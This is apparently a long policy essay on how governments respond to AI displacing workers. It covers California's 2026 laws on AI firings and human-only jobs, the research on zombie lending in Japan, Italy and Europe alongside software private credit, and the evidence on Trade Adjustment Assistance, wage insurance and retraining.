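### A person has to do the firing

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, regulates how employers discipline and dismiss workers. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025 and signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

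Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, lists managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples of that information. The worker must also receive a written notice that AI was the primary basis for the decision, a description of the data it used and the name of a person who can explain it.

The law's supporters had in mind software that monitors staff and recommends whom to punish. Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, reports that such products have led employers to dismiss people by mistake. The law could save the job of a warehouse worker whom a tracking system wrongly marks as idle.

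SB 947 does much less for a worker whose job AI can do. Managers at an insurer can decide for themselves to have software assess claims, and then dismiss 180 people. The AI replaces the staff without making any decision about them. The bill would probably matter only if the managers also used software to choose which 20 people to keep, and then they would have to check its choices against the personnel files. The insurer would still cut 180 jobs, though the check might change who lost them.

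On the same day, Newsom signed two other workplace laws, which restrict surveillance in bathrooms and systems that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Neither law protects workers from losing their jobs to technology.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of the cost of complying and the possible penalties. SB 951 passed the Assembly 56 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 10, after the legislature had removed most of the provisions that would have delayed layoffs.

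### Jobs that only people may hold

A few laws reserve jobs for people. California's AB 2148, which Newsom signed on 30 June 2026, defines both a public school employee and a contractor performing services in a public school as a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) lists teachers, principals, counsellors, nurses, psychologists and social workers, among others, so a school district cannot appoint an AI system as a counsellor.

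AB 2148 was originally a much broader bill. According to Local News Matters (2026), it would have restricted AI and other educational technology in schools and universities, and barred employers from requiring staff to use it. A California State Assembly analysis of an early version also lists a ban on dismissing or disciplining educators based on information from AI. Legislators dropped these clauses because they worried about how schools would implement them.

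SB 928 does the same for California State University, the country's largest public four-year university. It requires both a faculty employee and the "instructor of record", the person formally responsible for a course, to be a qualified person (GovBuddy, *SB 928*, 2026). The law became final on 27 August 2026. Laws from 2024 and 2025 did much the same for the state's community colleges, according to *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, a press release from the senator who wrote all three laws.

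SB 928 met almost no resistance, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Higher Education, *SB 928*, 2026). Local News Matters found few examples of the university trying to replace its teachers with AI, but Kevin Wehr, a sociology professor at Sacramento State, said he was worried about "closing the barn door after the horse has already gotten out". Acting early probably made the bill easier to pass, since hardly any students yet relied on an AI lecturer. The faculty union, which has 29,000 members, helped sponsor the bill, and no private company stood to lose an existing business.

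The public sector is also the easiest place to reserve work for people. If California reserves claims assessment, insurers in other states can undercut Californian ones, which will lobby against the rule. When California reserves teaching, it mostly restricts itself, and taxpayers bear any extra cost in small amounts that few will notice.

Neither law says how many people a school or university must employ, and SB 928 allows staff to use AI tools. A university that teaches 600 students in 20 groups of 30, each with its own lecturer, could instead put all 600 in one course under a single professor, have AI answer questions and mark first drafts, and still comply with the rule about the instructor of record. Union contracts or concerns about teaching quality might prevent that, but SB 928 would not. The laws stop AI from completely replacing a teacher, which almost nobody is attempting, but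 they allow schools and universities to gradually reduce the number of teachers, which would be harder to see.

Under a new tax credit for local news, outlets that publish original reporting can claim $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters, $15,000 for each one after that and $7,500 for each part-timer (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). A newsroom with eight full-time reporters would get $145,000, and would lose $30,000 of that if it replaced two of them with AI. If a reporter costs $70,000 a year, replacing both would save $110,000 instead of $140,000, before the cost of the AI.

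Unlike a general subsidy, the credit doesn't help AI-based newcomers, because a news site with no reporters gets nothing. But it is small compared with a salary, and if AI becomes able to do most of a reporter's work for a few thousand dollars a year, $15,000 will not keep many newsrooms from using it. The state also pays for reporters whom newsrooms would have kept anyway, as is usual with this kind of subsidy.

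Merchant, a journalist sympathetic to the unions, calls the new laws some of the strongest protections for workers against AI in the country, though he admits that they are also some of the only ones. He notes that several were scaled back before they passed.

Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. This notice would have been stronger than SB 951's, because a union that hears about a system before the employer buys it can bargain over whether and how to use it, while a worker who receives a layoff notice can do little except look for another job.

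### How many of the rules delay displacement

Nine of the measures described here have become law. This count excludes limits on robotaxis and laws that reserve medical decisions for clinicians, because legislators defend them mainly as safety measures. It also excludes proposals to limit data centres, because these would restrict the AI industry itself.

| Measure | Who benefits | Effect on displacement |
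|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form, California's SB 951, Connecticut's 2026 act | Workers in layoffs large enough to require notice | Reports it |
| California's SB 947 | Workers whom software recommends for discipline or dismissal | Adds a human check to a dismissal but does not stop AI from taking over the job |
| California's AB 2148, SB 928 and the two community college laws | School staff and college faculty | Blocks complete replacement but not smaller staffs |
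| California's tax credit for local news | Reporters | Makes replacement more expensive |

Three of the nine measures only provide for reporting on displacement, and one regulates how employers dismiss people. The other five, all Californian, could delay displacement. Four of them protect people in education, whom AI has hardly begun to replace, and the fifth concerns local news. The heaviest cuts have been elsewhere. Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry, and insurers more than doubled theirs.

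Lobbying theories would predict roughly this pattern. Teachers have licences and strong unions, and reporters have public sympathy and employers who wanted the same subsidy they did. Programmers and claims clerks have only the right, in three states, to learn whether AI was the reason they lost their jobs.

None of the nine measures provides payments to displaced workers. Layoff notices in California must describe the state's food assistance programme and job centres, but those exist for everybody. If the insurer dismissed its 180 clerks in California in August 2027, they would learn under the new laws which of their tasks the software was taking over. They would still get 60 days' notice, the same as before those laws.

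## What happened when lenders kept failing firms alive?

None of those nine measures provides loans to firms that AI has undercut, but a government can prop up failing firms without passing a law. In Japan in the 1990s, and in parts of Europe after the 2008 financial crisis, officials mostly let banks keep weak companies going by renewing loans that the companies had little hope of repaying.

### Why a bank renews a bad loan

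Suppose a bank has lent 100 to a firm whose assets would fetch only 30 if it closed. The bank can shut the firm down, collect the 30 and record a loss of 70. Or it can renew the loan at a low rate and, if the firm can't pay the interest, lend it the money to do so. At 2%, the bank lends the firm another 2 a year and keeps the loan in its accounts as sound.

The bank's choice depends on its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. International rules require a bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its loans, adjusted for risk. Suppose this bank has loans of 1,000 and capital of 100. If it closes the firm, its capital falls to 30, but it needs 72 to support its remaining loans of 900. It must then either raise money from investors who have just learned that it makes bad loans, or cut its lending to everybody else by more than half.

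Japan's rules on reserves gave banks a reason to renew loans to struggling firms. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, explain that a bank usually had to set aside 70% of a loan's value if it classed the loan as "at risk", but at most 15% if it restructured the loan, for example by cutting the interest rate. Restructuring could therefore keep a bank's capital above the required minimum.

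Renewing a loan can benefit a bank's shareholders even when it loses money on average. If the firm has a one-in-ten chance of recovering and repaying the full 100, and its assets will otherwise be worth only 20 when it closes, the bank can expect to collect 28 by renewing. That is less than the 30 it could collect today. But if the bank is close to failing, its shareholders gain if the firm recovers, while the state, which guarantees the deposits, bears much of the extra loss if the firm fails.

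A supervisor who looked closely could stop this, but would then have to deal with the consequences. Japanese share prices fell about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992, so many loans went bad at once. If the banks had admitted how many, some would have needed public money, and many of their borrowers would have closed. *Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren 2003, final version 2005) describes a government with a growing deficit and voters who were tired of paying for bank rescues. Banks that refused credit were also publicly criticized for making the recession worse.

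Japanese officials denied that the banks were short of capital. The Ministry of Finance insisted in 1997 that they would need no public money, and in 2002 the Financial Services Agency, the banking supervisor, still called them well capitalised. But the head of the central bank told parliament that the banks' reported capital ratio of 11% in March 2001 would have been 7% under American standards. When one bank, Shinsei, tried to be strict with its borrowers, the agency's commissioner said Shinsei "should behave in line with other Japanese banks".

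The politics of keeping failing firms alive resemble those of a tariff, except that the public is even less likely to notice the harm. Workers know what they have lost when their firm closes, but people whom a healthy competitor would have hired if a failing firm had closed don't know they missed out on a job.

### Where the credit went in Japan

Peek and Rosengren matched listed Japanese firms with each of their banks from 1993 to 1999. For each of the 96,565 combinations of firm, bank and year, they checked whether the bank had increased its loans to the firm. If banks had been choosing good credit risks, stronger firms would have been more likely to get an increase.

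Weaker firms were more likely to get more credit. Peek and Rosengren estimate that a firm whose return on assets was five percentage points lower than another's had about 30% higher odds of getting more credit, even at a bank well above its capital minimum. At banks within one percentage point of the minimum, the figure was nearer 50%, though the difference between the two groups of banks was only marginally significant. Between 1996 and 1998, the share prices of firms that had received more credit did about 2.4% worse over the following year than those of other firms, which is evidence against the possibility that the banks knew something good about these firms that their accounts didn't show.

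Main banks, the principal lenders to each firm, favoured weak firms the most, and government-controlled banks also favoured them. Insurers and other non-bank lenders with no corporate ties to the borrower showed no significant tendency to do so. They had less reason to, because they were under less official pressure and felt less obligation to the firm.

Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) "Unnatural Selection"*, reanalysed the published data. In this kind of statistical model, the coefficient on a combination of two factors doesn't by itself measure their joint effect, so they calculated that effect directly. They confirmed that thinly capitalised banks favoured weak firms, but found that better capitalised banks did too. This makes government pressure and loyalty to old customers more plausible as explanations, and accounting less so. But reported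 capital was a poor guide to real capital in Japan, so some of the apparently stronger banks may have had just as much to hide.

### What it did to healthy firms

Caballero and colleagues wanted to know how the favoured firms affected their competitors. They couldn't see which loans were subsidised, so they identified subsidised firms from their interest payments. For each listed firm, they calculated the least interest it could plausibly have paid without a subsidy. They used the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, for its bank loans and the lowest recent rate on convertible bonds for its other borrowing. If a firm had bank loans of 80 when the prime rate was 2%, and bonds of 20 when the lowest bond rate was zero, its minimum was 1.6. If it paid only 1.2, they concluded that it was subsidised and counted it as a zombie.

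The researchers deliberately ignored profits when deciding which firms were zombies. If they had counted unprofitable firms as zombies, industries with many zombies would have done poorly by definition, and the researchers could not have tested whether zombies were the cause.

On this measure, between 5% and 15% of listed firms were zombies up to 1993, more than a quarter in every year after 1994, and roughly 30% in the early 2000s. Zombies were smaller than average and held about 15% of assets. Their share of assets rose from about 4% to 20% in construction, but only from 3% to 10% in manufacturing. Caballero and colleagues suggest that foreign competition may explain part of the difference, because banks would have had to give manufacturers enormous subsidies to protect them from rivals abroad. Foreign firms took over many of the struggling carmakers instead.

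Zombie firms hurt healthy ones by staying in the market. In an ordinary downturn, the weakest firms lose workers and customers to stronger ones. A zombie firm keeps its staff, which holds wages up, and keeps selling, which holds prices down. Healthy competitors then earn too little to justify expanding, and new firms may never open.

Caballero and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing industries and years with more and fewer zombies. They calculate that if zombies' share of assets in wholesale trade had stayed at its earlier average, the typical healthy wholesaler would have invested an extra 43% of its capital between 1993 and 2002, or more than three and a half years of normal investment. By the same method, the typical healthy property developer's staff would have grown by 9.5 percentage points more over the decade.

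Those estimates may be too high, because a year with many zombies is usually also a bad year for the industry, which could explain some of the losses. Caballero and colleagues therefore also gave a lower estimate, which counts only how much worse healthy firms did relative to the zombies. By that estimate, the wholesaler's lost investment would be 17% of capital and the developer's lost hiring about 3 points.

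Economists later found similar effects in Europe. In the summer of 2012 the European Central Bank announced a programme to buy the bonds of troubled governments. The announcement raised the value of the bonds that banks already held, which strengthened the banks. In *Whatever It Takes* (2019), Acharya, Eisert and colleagues found that banks that were still weak afterwards went on lending to zombies. The borrowers did not use the money to hire or invest, and creditworthy firms in industries with many zombies suffered. In 2018 Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot reported similar harm to healthy firms across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

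### The case against the usual test

*Don't feed the zombies* (2019), a summary of the European study by one author's school, IESE Business School, singled out Italy as the place where zombie lending had most prolonged the crisis. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini studied Italy in much more detail in *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2017) and disagreed. Their data cover almost every relationship between a bank and an incorporated firm from 2008 to 2013, including the small firms that earlier studies left out. They counted a firm as a zombie if its debts exceeded 40% of its assets and its return on assets was below the interest rate the safest firms paid.

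They did find zombie lending. When a weak bank and a strong bank lent to the same firm, the weak bank was more likely to cut credit if the firm was healthy, but not if it was a zombie. Across places and industries, zombies grew faster where weak banks did more of the lending, but the wage bills, capital and sales of healthy firms were about the same.

Schivardi and colleagues suggest that healthy firms relied on cash reserves and new money from their owners, and did not much want to expand in a recession that cut Italy's output by almost 10%. Keeping zombies alive also had benefits. Firms grew faster when their suppliers included many zombies that borrowed from weak banks, presumably because those suppliers kept delivering. Service businesses, which depend on local customers, gained relative to manufacturers, probably because zombies' employees still had wages to spend.

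Manufacturers in areas with weak banks still did worse, and employment at healthy firms in general also seemed to suffer once more statistical controls were added. If every weak bank had had as much capital as the median bank, the failure rate of healthy firms would have been about 0.2 percentage points lower, a drop of a tenth, and that of zombie firms 0.4 points higher. The effect on total output would have been very small.

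Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020), in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending*, explain why earlier studies could find large harm where there was none. A version of their example starts with an industry in which firms grow by 2% a year on average, and about two-thirds of them are within one percentage point of that. If any shrinking firm counts as a zombie, about 2% of firms are zombies. They shrink by 0.4% on average, while the healthy firms grow by 2.1%. Then a recession cuts every firm's growth by exactly one percentage point, without any firm having harmed another.

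| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that are zombies | 2% | 16% |
| Average growth of zombies | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Average growth of healthy firms | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Gap between the two | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |

The zombies' average hardly changes, because many firms that were growing slowly have joined the group, and they are better than the zombies already there. The healthy firms' average falls much further. An economist who compared the two years would see that there were more zombies and that healthy firms had done worse relative to them, and would conclude that the zombies had caused this. The standard precaution of subtracting whatever happened to the whole industry that year doesn't help, because the distortion is in the gap between the two groups.

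The bias can also run the other way. If a few firms grow extremely fast and most barely grow, the same recession can widen the gap and hide real harm. Schivardi and colleagues argue that the first case is more likely in practice. When they ran the usual test on their Italian data, it showed harm. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the zombies' share, healthy firms' capital growth fell by about 0.4 points relative to the zombies', compared with 0.8 in Japan and 0.2 in the European study. The estimated harm disappeared when they replaced the share of zombies with the weakness of local banks, which conditions in a single local industry could hardly have caused.

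This criticism applies most clearly to studies that define zombie firms by performance. Adalet McGowan and her co-authors used only interest coverage, a firm's earnings relative to its interest bill, which falls in any recession. The European study required both cheap credit and a poor credit rating. Caballero and colleagues used cheap credit alone, which avoids the most obvious form of the problem. Schivardi and colleagues reply that banks give more cheap credit when more firms are in trouble, so even this measure rises in bad times. However, Caballero and colleagues found no effect in a similar test on American firms, which suggests that the method doesn't always show harm, although their American data on debt were poor.

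A study of Portugal by Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo is harder to dismiss because it relied on a regulatory change that squeezed some banks more than others, the kind of outside shock that Schivardi and colleagues recommend. It still found that weak banks hurt healthy firms. *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation* (2024) describes the wider effects of zombie lending as poorly understood.

Researchers largely agree that weak banks favour weak borrowers. How much this harms everyone else is uncertain and probably depends on the state of the economy. When a zombie firm closes in a deep recession, its workers may not find other jobs and its customers may not find another supplier. If AI undercuts a firm while the rest of the economy is growing, keeping the firm open does less good, because its workers and customers can go elsewhere. Schivardi and colleagues themselves say that the effect on efficiency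 may matter in the long run.

### Software companies and their lenders in 2026

The business software industry, which borrowed heavily from private credit funds, is the obvious place to look for the same behaviour today. These funds lend investors' money directly to companies, often ones that private equity firms have bought with borrowed money. Lenders liked software because customers paid by subscription and seldom switched, and low interest rates in 2021 fuelled a boom in such deals. After Anthropic released the AI tool Claude Cowork in early 2026, investors began to fear that companies would use such tools to make their own software and cancel their subscriptions.

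Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reports that software's share of private lending to companies owned by private equity has fallen to 15% of the money lent so far in 2026, from 22% in 2025 and a peak of 27%. Some of the old loans are in trouble. Most of this year's software deals have been refinancings or extensions by existing lenders, because new lenders are hard to find. Extensions have also been common among software companies with more widely held loans. In July the security company Proofpoint got more time to repay $4.3 billion. Sophos, another security company, postponed repayment of $1.66 billion and €450 million after talks about a new private loan failed.

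Some borrowers have also deferred their interest through an arrangement called payment in kind, in which the lender adds the interest to the debt. A company that owes 100 at 10% and defers everything for three years will owe about 133, and if it has lost customers to AI in the meantime, it will have less money to pay with. According to PYMNTS's *Private Credit Firms Pull Back From Payment-In-Kind Perks* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, some in the industry regard a request to defer interest after the loan has begun as a "shadow default".

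Lenders are becoming stricter about letting borrowers defer interest. About 13.5% of new private loans in the second quarter of 2026 allowed this, down from 25% at the end of 2025. Lenders are also lending less to software companies and others that AI might disrupt. But the deferral figures cover only new loans. A lender that refuses deferral to new customers can still grant it to an existing one that is about to default, and those later concessions most resemble Japan's.

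Not all of this is zombie lending. A company that pays its interest in full and gets an extension is not a zombie, even if no new lender would have replaced the old one. The credit is generally not cheap, either. Calero, which makes expense-management software, borrowed $350 million this year at 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, from a lender that replaced two existing ones. Japan's banks lent more to their weakest customers, while American funds are lending less to software as a whole and charging more to borrowers they doubt, which is closer to how Japan's unaffiliated non-bank lenders behaved.

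Lenders gave many software companies with little or no profit loans based on their subscription revenue, because they expected fast growth. A test based on interest coverage would wrongly count many of those companies as zombies from the day they borrowed. The Japanese interest test would miss real zombies, because deferring interest is in effect a new loan that pays the interest on the old one, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses new loans at normal rates that go to repay old debts. Some software companies are probably zombies, and the best evidence would be a count of the interest deferrals that borrowers requested after the loan began.

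The private equity firms that own the companies will take the first losses, followed by the funds' investors. Banks also bear some of the risk because they sometimes lend alongside the funds. The American bank PNC, for example, led the group of lenders that financed a merger of two software companies, Highspot and Seismic. In Japan, by contrast, the state backed the lenders by guaranteeing deposits. The 2026 deals appear to be private bargains, made without public guarantees or pressure from officials, so they do not yet count as political protection.

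When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, governments quickly set up financial support for small and medium-sized firms. By 20 April, 52 of the 54 countries in an OECD survey had done so. Schivardi and colleagues defended such support at the time, arguing that most of it would go to sound firms because the pandemic had hit sound firms and zombies alike. They estimated that Italy's zombies, about 11% of its firms, would have a shortfall of 7 billion euros by the end of the year, compared with 65 billion for sound firms.

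If a government offered the 2020 guarantee scheme again in response to AI, a much larger share of the money would probably go to firms that can't recover. A restaurant that closed for a lockdown could expect its customers to return, but a software company whose customers now make their own software probably can't. A guarantee also gives the bank less reason to check whether a firm can recover, since the state will cover the loss.

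### What cheap credit does to the spread of AI

A cheap loan to an incumbent may slow its AI-based rivals a little, even though it does not restrict them. By the reasoning of Caballero and colleagues, a software company that should have closed will keep cutting its prices to hold on to customers, so an AI-based newcomer will earn less and may attract less investment. This effect is probably weaker for AI than it was for Japanese construction. A newcomer with very few employees doesn't need to hire workers away from the old firm, and large AI developers sell to so many industries that a few surviving firms in one of them will hardly affect their income.

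The support also becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. A software company with annual sales of 100 and costs of 90 might lose a fifth of its customers to AI each year. Its sales would fall to 80, then 64, then 51. If it couldn't cut its costs, its lenders would have to cover a shortfall of 10 in the first year, 26 in the second and 39 in the third. Japan's banks had the same problem with manufacturers, because their foreign rivals kept improving.

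A rescue loan may speed up or slow down a firm's use of AI. The firm could spend the money on AI and dismiss its staff, as the insurer in the earlier example could. The European evidence suggests that many such firms would do little with the money, since zombie firms there neither hired nor invested. But Vukelj reports that in 2026 software companies can still borrow from private lenders if they explain convincingly how they will benefit from AI. Lenders who think this way will speed up the use of AI in the companies they support, at a time when those companies are short of money and have little to spare for testing it.

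Credit helps workers only while the firm keeps employing them. Caballero and colleagues argue that Japan might have gained enough from letting its zombie firms close to afford a very generous package for the workers who lost their jobs.

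## Did help for workers displaced by trade work, and did it weaken calls for barriers?

For sixty years the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a modest package of help for workers displaced by trade. Who received it depended partly on chance, so economists know more about its effects than about those of most such programmes.

### A promise in return for lower tariffs

In 1954 David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed federal help for workers who lost their jobs to trade. The presidential commission he sat on rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. It succeeded in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and needed the unions' support. Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, describe trade adjustment assistance (TAA) as part of the package that brought organised labour behind the trade negotiations of the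 1960s. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the programme's goals as easing the transition, compensating injury and "bleed[ing] political pressure for protectionism".

The bargain went badly for the unions. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that Congress tightened the eligibility rules while negotiating the law, and that the tariff commission then interpreted them even more strictly. In more than six years the commission received 26 applications and approved none. By the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance". Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts this kind of problem. The unions had dropped their resistance to lower tariffs before they received anything, and had no way to enforce the promise of help.

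Congress rebuilt TAA in 1974, while also creating a faster procedure for approving trade deals. It loosened the eligibility rules, raised the benefits and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. About 1.3 million workers won approval between 1975 and 1981. President Reagan then persuaded Congress to cut the payments, and the share of claims that officials approved fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Congress expanded the programme again in 1993, alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement, and in 2002, when the president wanted new authority to negotiate trade deals. In 2009 it opened the programme to service workers for the first time.

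Workers applied as a group, through a petition to the Department of Labor from three or more of them or from their employer, union or state career centre. An investigator, who could subpoena company records, then decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs. One approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant from a year before the petition to two years after the decision. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) puts the median benefit at about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in income support, for up to three years.

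If the insurer in the earlier example had moved its 180 claims jobs abroad, and all the clerks had trained for two years at those rates, TAA would have cost about $8 million. The insurer would have saved $9 million a year in wages. In practice, only a quarter to a half of eligible workers took up the main benefits.

The programme was also small compared with the damage. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China destroyed as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Leibenluft notes that TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and that fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Ten years at that rate would have covered 1.3 million people and trained fewer than half a million, including some who had lost their jobs to competition from countries other than China. Autor and his co-authors found that workers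 in the industries China hit hardest turned to disability insurance more than to TAA.

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers lapse on 30 June 2022. The U.S. Department of Labor (2022) said that the termination would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. People kept applying, and by December 2024 the department had 995 petitions, covering 150,058 workers, that the law barred it from investigating, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

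### Lenient and strict investigators

Economists can't tell whether TAA worked just by comparing workers who got it with workers who didn't, because investigators were supposed to approve the workers whom imports had hurt most. In Hyman's comparison, approved workers earned $964 a year less than rejected ones after the training period, but they might have earned even less without help.

Hyman got round this by using differences between the department's investigators. The department assigned petitions mainly according to which investigators had room in their caseload, and some approved far more petitions than others. Workers from the same industry could therefore have quite different chances of getting help, depending on who handled their petition. A petition was about 6 percentage points more likely to succeed with an investigator whose overall approval rate was 10 points higher. Hyman checked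 that lenient investigators hadn't received systematically different workers, then compared the later earnings of workers whose petitions went to more and less lenient investigators, using employers' tax records from 24 states and the District of Columbia.

Workers who received Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. In counties with high unemployment, workers with TAA were also about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

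But the yearly gain shrank steadily and had disappeared by the tenth year. It lasted in states where people trained for longer, so Hyman suspects that the shorter courses taught skills that soon went out of date. He estimates that the programme returned between 0% and 9% a year to society, after allowing for the cost of raising the taxes to pay for it. The extra tax that trainees paid did not cover what the government spent on them.

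Hyman's method measures the effect on borderline cases, because any investigator would have approved a plant that imports had clearly ruined. His data also omit Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, where trade did a lot of harm.

### The official verdict in 2012

The Department of Labor's own evaluation was much less favourable. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, matched TAA recipients with unemployed workers of similar age, education, work history and location who were not eligible for it. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, TAA participants earned either about the same as the others or $3,300 less, depending on the comparison group. Of the participants who had trained for an occupation and were working by then, only 37% had a job in that occupation. The evaluation estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, of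 which participants bore about half. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited these findings as a reason to let the programme expire.

Both studies found that participants lost a lot of income in the first two years, and their findings differ mainly on the years after that. The evaluation's timing was unlucky. Most of its participants lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and about half of the trainees finished their courses after the 2007–2009 recession had begun, while workers in the comparison group had mostly gone back to work before it. Four years is also a short time to judge training that could last more than two years. About half of the participants received income support but no TAA-funded training, and they did worse than the trainees, so the average for all participants is weak evidence about the effect of training itself.

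Hyman's study is more convincing about cause and effect, because the evaluation relied on matching, which can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The evaluation is more representative, because its states contained almost 90% of eligible workers. Together they suggest that long, well-chosen training can help, that much of the training TAA paid for was neither long nor well chosen, and that few people benefit in the first several years.

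D'Amico and Schochet added that if TAA had made free trade even modestly easier to enact, the programme's benefits would have exceeded its costs. So it might have been worth having even if it did nothing for the workers.

### Paying people to take a worse job

Wage insurance has a better record. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. It covered up to half of the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a maximum total of $10,000 under the rules described in the 2012 evaluation. If the clerk in the earlier example, whose pay fell by $12,000, was at least 50, she would have received $6,000 in the first year and the remaining $4,000 in the second.

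*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which wage insurance becomes available. This comparison alone would have been misleading, because disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and some people who get it stop looking for work. The study therefore made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, who faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance, and subtracted that difference from the first.

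Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years. Over four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just under 50, who earned about $69,000 in total. Nearly all of the gain came from finding work sooner. The government's extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment payments more than covered the subsidies.

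Those results are for people of about 50, and for a programme too small to affect the labour market around it. If AI displaced a million clerks and wage insurance led them all to apply for the same lower-paid jobs, some would find work at the expense of other applicants. Eligible workers also switched industries no more often than others, so an insurance clerk could quickly take another office job and lose that one to AI as well.

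### Can people in AI-exposed jobs retrain?

Benjamin Hyman also studied retraining for workers whose jobs AI might do. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Hyman, Lahey and colleagues used records from the main federal job-training programme, which mostly serves low-income and recently dismissed workers. They scored each person's previous occupation by how suitable its tasks were for AI. The most exposed occupations included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. They then matched about 108,000 trainees with similar people from equally exposed occupations who had received only job-search help.

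Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. This gain was large, though about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for work heavily exposed to AI gained about $1,040, or 29% less than exposed workers in general. In an updated version with data up to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that exposed workers' gains had risen from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because they moved into occupations that AI affected less.

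This is encouraging, but the researchers could follow people for only three quarters after training, too short a time to show whether the gains will fade over a decade, as TAA's did. They also counted only people who had earnings in all of those quarters, and many training records lacked the occupation codes they needed. The gains from training were largest when employers were struggling to fill vacancies. Workers adapted mainly by moving to jobs less exposed to AI, which will work less well as AI becomes able to do more of those jobs. A claims clerk who became a medical records clerk in 2023, for example, would have counted as a success even if AI could later do the new job.

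### Did the aid quiet calls for barriers?

Kennedy's advisers had hoped that helping displaced workers would bring political as well as economic benefits. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, compared changes in the president's share of the vote with local job losses. Voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially to offshoring, than for other job losses. Between 2000 and 2004, this effect was weaker in places where the government had approved aid for more of the affected workers. The effect was small. According to the political science site Good Authority, Margalit estimated that trade-related job losses reduced the governing party's national vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2004.

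People can vote against a president without wanting tariffs. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc, 2021) looked directly at demands for trade barriers, such as requests for duties on cheap foreign steel. After accounting for how badly imports had hit each county, it found fewer such demands in counties where more TAA petitions had succeeded. The pattern also held within the steel industry.

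Plant closures could also explain why TAA went with fewer demands for barriers, since a closed plant's former workers can petition for aid but there is no longer an owner to ask for duties. If that were the full explanation, failed petitions should also have gone with fewer demands, because they followed layoffs too. Leibenluft reports that they did not. The aid itself therefore probably made some difference, though not enough to stop President Trump from raising tariffs in his first term, perhaps because the programme missed most of the people it was meant for.

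For AI, this suggests that paying displaced workers may speed up deployment. Clerks with two years of wage insurance have less reason to ask their legislature for a human-in-the-loop rule. Without any aid, a rule or a ban may be the only help they can ask for. A government that wants AI to spread quickly might therefore consider compensation worth the money even if the training achieves nothing, which is the reasoning D'Amico and Schochet applied to free trade. Whether the public would be better off depends on what the blocked rule would have done. If it would have prevented serious accidents, the public would also bear the harm from those accidents, which the compensation budget doesn't include.

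Politicians had a stronger reason to compensate workers displaced by trade than they have to compensate those displaced by AI. Kennedy couldn't cut tariffs without Congress, where the unions had allies. AI mostly spreads without new laws, so governments don't need to offer clerks compensation in return for their consent until the clerks are close to winning a restriction. This may partly explain why compensation comes up so rarely in parliamentary debates about AI.

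### When slower automation is efficient

Economists usually prefer to let a new technology spread and compensate the people it harms. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing its spread can sometimes be better, even for a government that does not want to redistribute income.

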